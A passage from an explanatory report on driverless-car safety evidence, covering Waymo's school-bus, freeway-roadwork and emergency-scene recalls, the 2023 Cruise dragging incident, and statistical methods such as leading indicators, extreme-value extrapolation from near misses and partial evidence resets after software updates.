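More cars passed school buses in Austin in January 2026, after the first fix, and the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined the cause. A remote worker may have contributed to one case by wrongly confirming that no children were present, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), from the news aggregator Head Topics. A change to the driving software would not have prevented that mistake. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing the recall because most of the reported incidents had happened after the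 fix. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Later changes may have worked better. Twelve citations in about seven weeks is 1.7 a week. If the rate fell to a tenth of that, there would be a 5 per cent chance of no citations in about 18 school weeks. There are roughly that many school weeks between March and early November, so having no citations in that period would be fair evidence of a large improvement. But citations depend on somebody reporting the car, and NHTSA is reviewing incidents, not only citations.

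### Roadworks on freeways

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix, five of them on the same day, drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

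Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. New software recognised roadworks better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be driving through them. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the federal filings, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a coned-off area three days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It was still working on the remedy on 20 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed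 freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

Driverless freeway driving and the motorway safety case both assume that the car will notice roadworks in time. Each fix was a reasonable response to the entries before it. For example, a list of planned closures addresses a missed ramp sign but does not help a car that misjudges a row of cones. We would expect this pattern from the heavy tail that Koopman warned about, but poor fixes for a single problem could also produce it.

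Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the 11 autumn entries and that no car collided with anything, but this is weak reassurance. Even if the entries were independent, 11 without a collision are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision in nearly one entry in four. They were probably not independent, because the cars run the same software. The DMV acted without waiting for a collision, and now requires evidence that the cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles before they return.

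Waymo has gone back to supervised operation on freeways, where it is still testing with specialists at the wheel, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Land Line and the Los Angeles Times both say that California's ban also covers testing, so the supervised tests may be outside California, or the ban may apply only to tests without a driver.

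### Emergency crews and the assumption that stopping is safe

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers that driverless vehicles were interfering with police and other emergency crews in "a clear pattern". Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. According to Mondaq (2026), the agency called this a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm, which occurs without a malfunction.

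The letter contained no performance standard, only a request for developers to propose solutions, so there is no single fix to judge yet. A bill in Congress would go further by requiring an emergency hotline with calls answered within 30 seconds and letting the authorities close an area to driverless cars for up to 72 hours, with two minutes to comply.

One of Waymo's November recalls concerns hand signals. In May a car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction ahead cleared, the car drove on and hit another vehicle, Tiền Phong reports. The software had not kept the stop order in force while the officer was hidden. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, too recently to know whether the change works.

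Other failures come from the fallback manoeuvre. When a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at junctions. They held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 of them, according to Head Topics. A safety case can treat a stationary car in a city street as safe if cars stop one at a time, but dozens stopped at once by a common cause can block the streets that fire engines need.

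General Motors' subsidiary Cruise had earlier faced a different form of the problem. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Its software had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling over would normally be sensible. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, giving as one reason that the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

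### Warning signs before a crash

Leading indicators are measurements that change before the crash rate does, such as the rates of near misses, interventions by the runtime monitor, and events that contradict an assumption in the safety case. All of these events are much more common than serious crashes, so operators can detect a change in their rates sooner.

Events that contradict an assumption are the easiest to interpret. The motorway safety case allows one fatal crash caused by leaving the operating domain per 100 million hours. If 1 in 100 unnoticed entries into roadworks ends in a fatal crash, the car may make one such entry per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars would then make one about every six weeks. If the assumption were right, the chance of two separate entries in the same week would be just over 1 per cent, so two would give the company good reason to stop and investigate.

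Monitor interventions are harder to interpret. If they become rarer, the learned controller may have improved, or the monitor may have stopped detecting the controller's errors. Engineers can tell which by regularly testing the monitor with known errors.

The school-bus case shows that an indicator can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, since a rise in illegal passes led Waymo's engineers to the fault. Using an indicator to predict the number of serious crashes is harder, because the ratio of injury crashes to serious ones can differ between drivers. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers has about 18 injury crashes for each serious one. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes and three serious ones, a ratio of 61 to one. At the human ratio, they would have had about ten serious crashes, and the probability of three or fewer occurring by chance would be less than 1 per cent. Waymo's cars had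 fewer serious crashes than the human ratio predicts, but another controller could have more.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate a crash rate from near misses without relying on a human ratio. Engineers choose a measure of danger, such as the lowest time to collision in each encounter, and record every encounter that passes a threshold. They then fit a curve to how far past the threshold these encounters went, and extend it to the point of collision. A common choice gives the probability that an encounter passes the threshold by more than *y* as

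(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ describes the typical size of the excess and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ).

Suppose the motorway car's time to collision falls below 2 seconds once every 100 hours, and σ is 0.2 seconds. The time to collision is zero in a crash, so *y* is 2 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a collision | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
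| −0.05 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.05 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

With 400 near misses, collected in 40,000 hours, the standard error of ξ is about 0.05. Setting ξ one standard error above and below zero gives collision estimates that differ by a factor of more than 300. With 10,000 near misses, collected in a million hours, the factor falls to about three. A million hours is far less driving than the 30 million hours of a failure-free test, though engineers would still have to estimate what share of the collisions would be fatal.

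The larger uncertainty is whether crashes lie on the same curve as near misses. Near misses give no warning of a lorry that the network never detects. Multilevel splitting has the same weakness. Road-safety researchers have mostly used these estimates at busy junctions, where police records contain enough crashes to check them. A fleet with three serious crashes has too few to check them well.

### How much evidence survives an update

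Under the cautious rule, the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero after every change, so earlier experience no longer counts. The school-bus fault in Waymo's cars supports this rule. The cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles could not have revealed the fault, which appeared within weeks of the next release.

But frequent updates would then rule out any long record, and Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that dividing the miles by release would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers have long pooled several manufacturers' versions of automatic emergency braking. Waymo uses the pooled record to measure the effect of the service so far, and assesses each new release separately before using it. The distinction is sound, but it means that the 95 per cent reduction describes past releases and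 does not by itself show that the next one is safe.

Engineers can carry part of the record over if they state how likely an update is to do harm. Suppose the previous version of the motorway car had met its target, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the update adds a fault causing one fatal crash per million hours. After *T* hours without a fatal crash, the odds that the fault is there are

(0.1/0.9) × e^(−10⁻⁶*T*).

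Reducing the probability of a fault to 1 per cent takes 2.4 million hours, or 100 days for 1,000 cars. A full reset would take 3.4 years. The saving depends on the initial 10 per cent estimate, which the company would have to justify from its past updates. A fault that caused crashes less often would take longer to rule out.

Engineers could gather further evidence by running the new version in shadow mode before release and looking for situations in which its decisions differ from those of the version in control. Police issued the 12 school-bus citations over roughly 14 million miles of driving, so two million miles of shadow driving, which the fleet covers in a week, might have revealed one or two cases in which the old version stayed stopped and the new one would have driven on. As with a simulator replay, the comparison is valid only until the two versions would act differently.

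A partial reset is also easier if engineers keep separate records for each component and situation, as Herd and colleagues do. If the company retrains only the motorway car's network, the tests of the brakes and the lidar remain valid. The engineers have to repeat the 7,500 staged-obstacle tests, which takes 750 hours on the track. They also have to recheck that the unchanged monitor catches 99 per cent of the network's errors, because the new network may fail in different conditions, including some in which the lidar also works badly.
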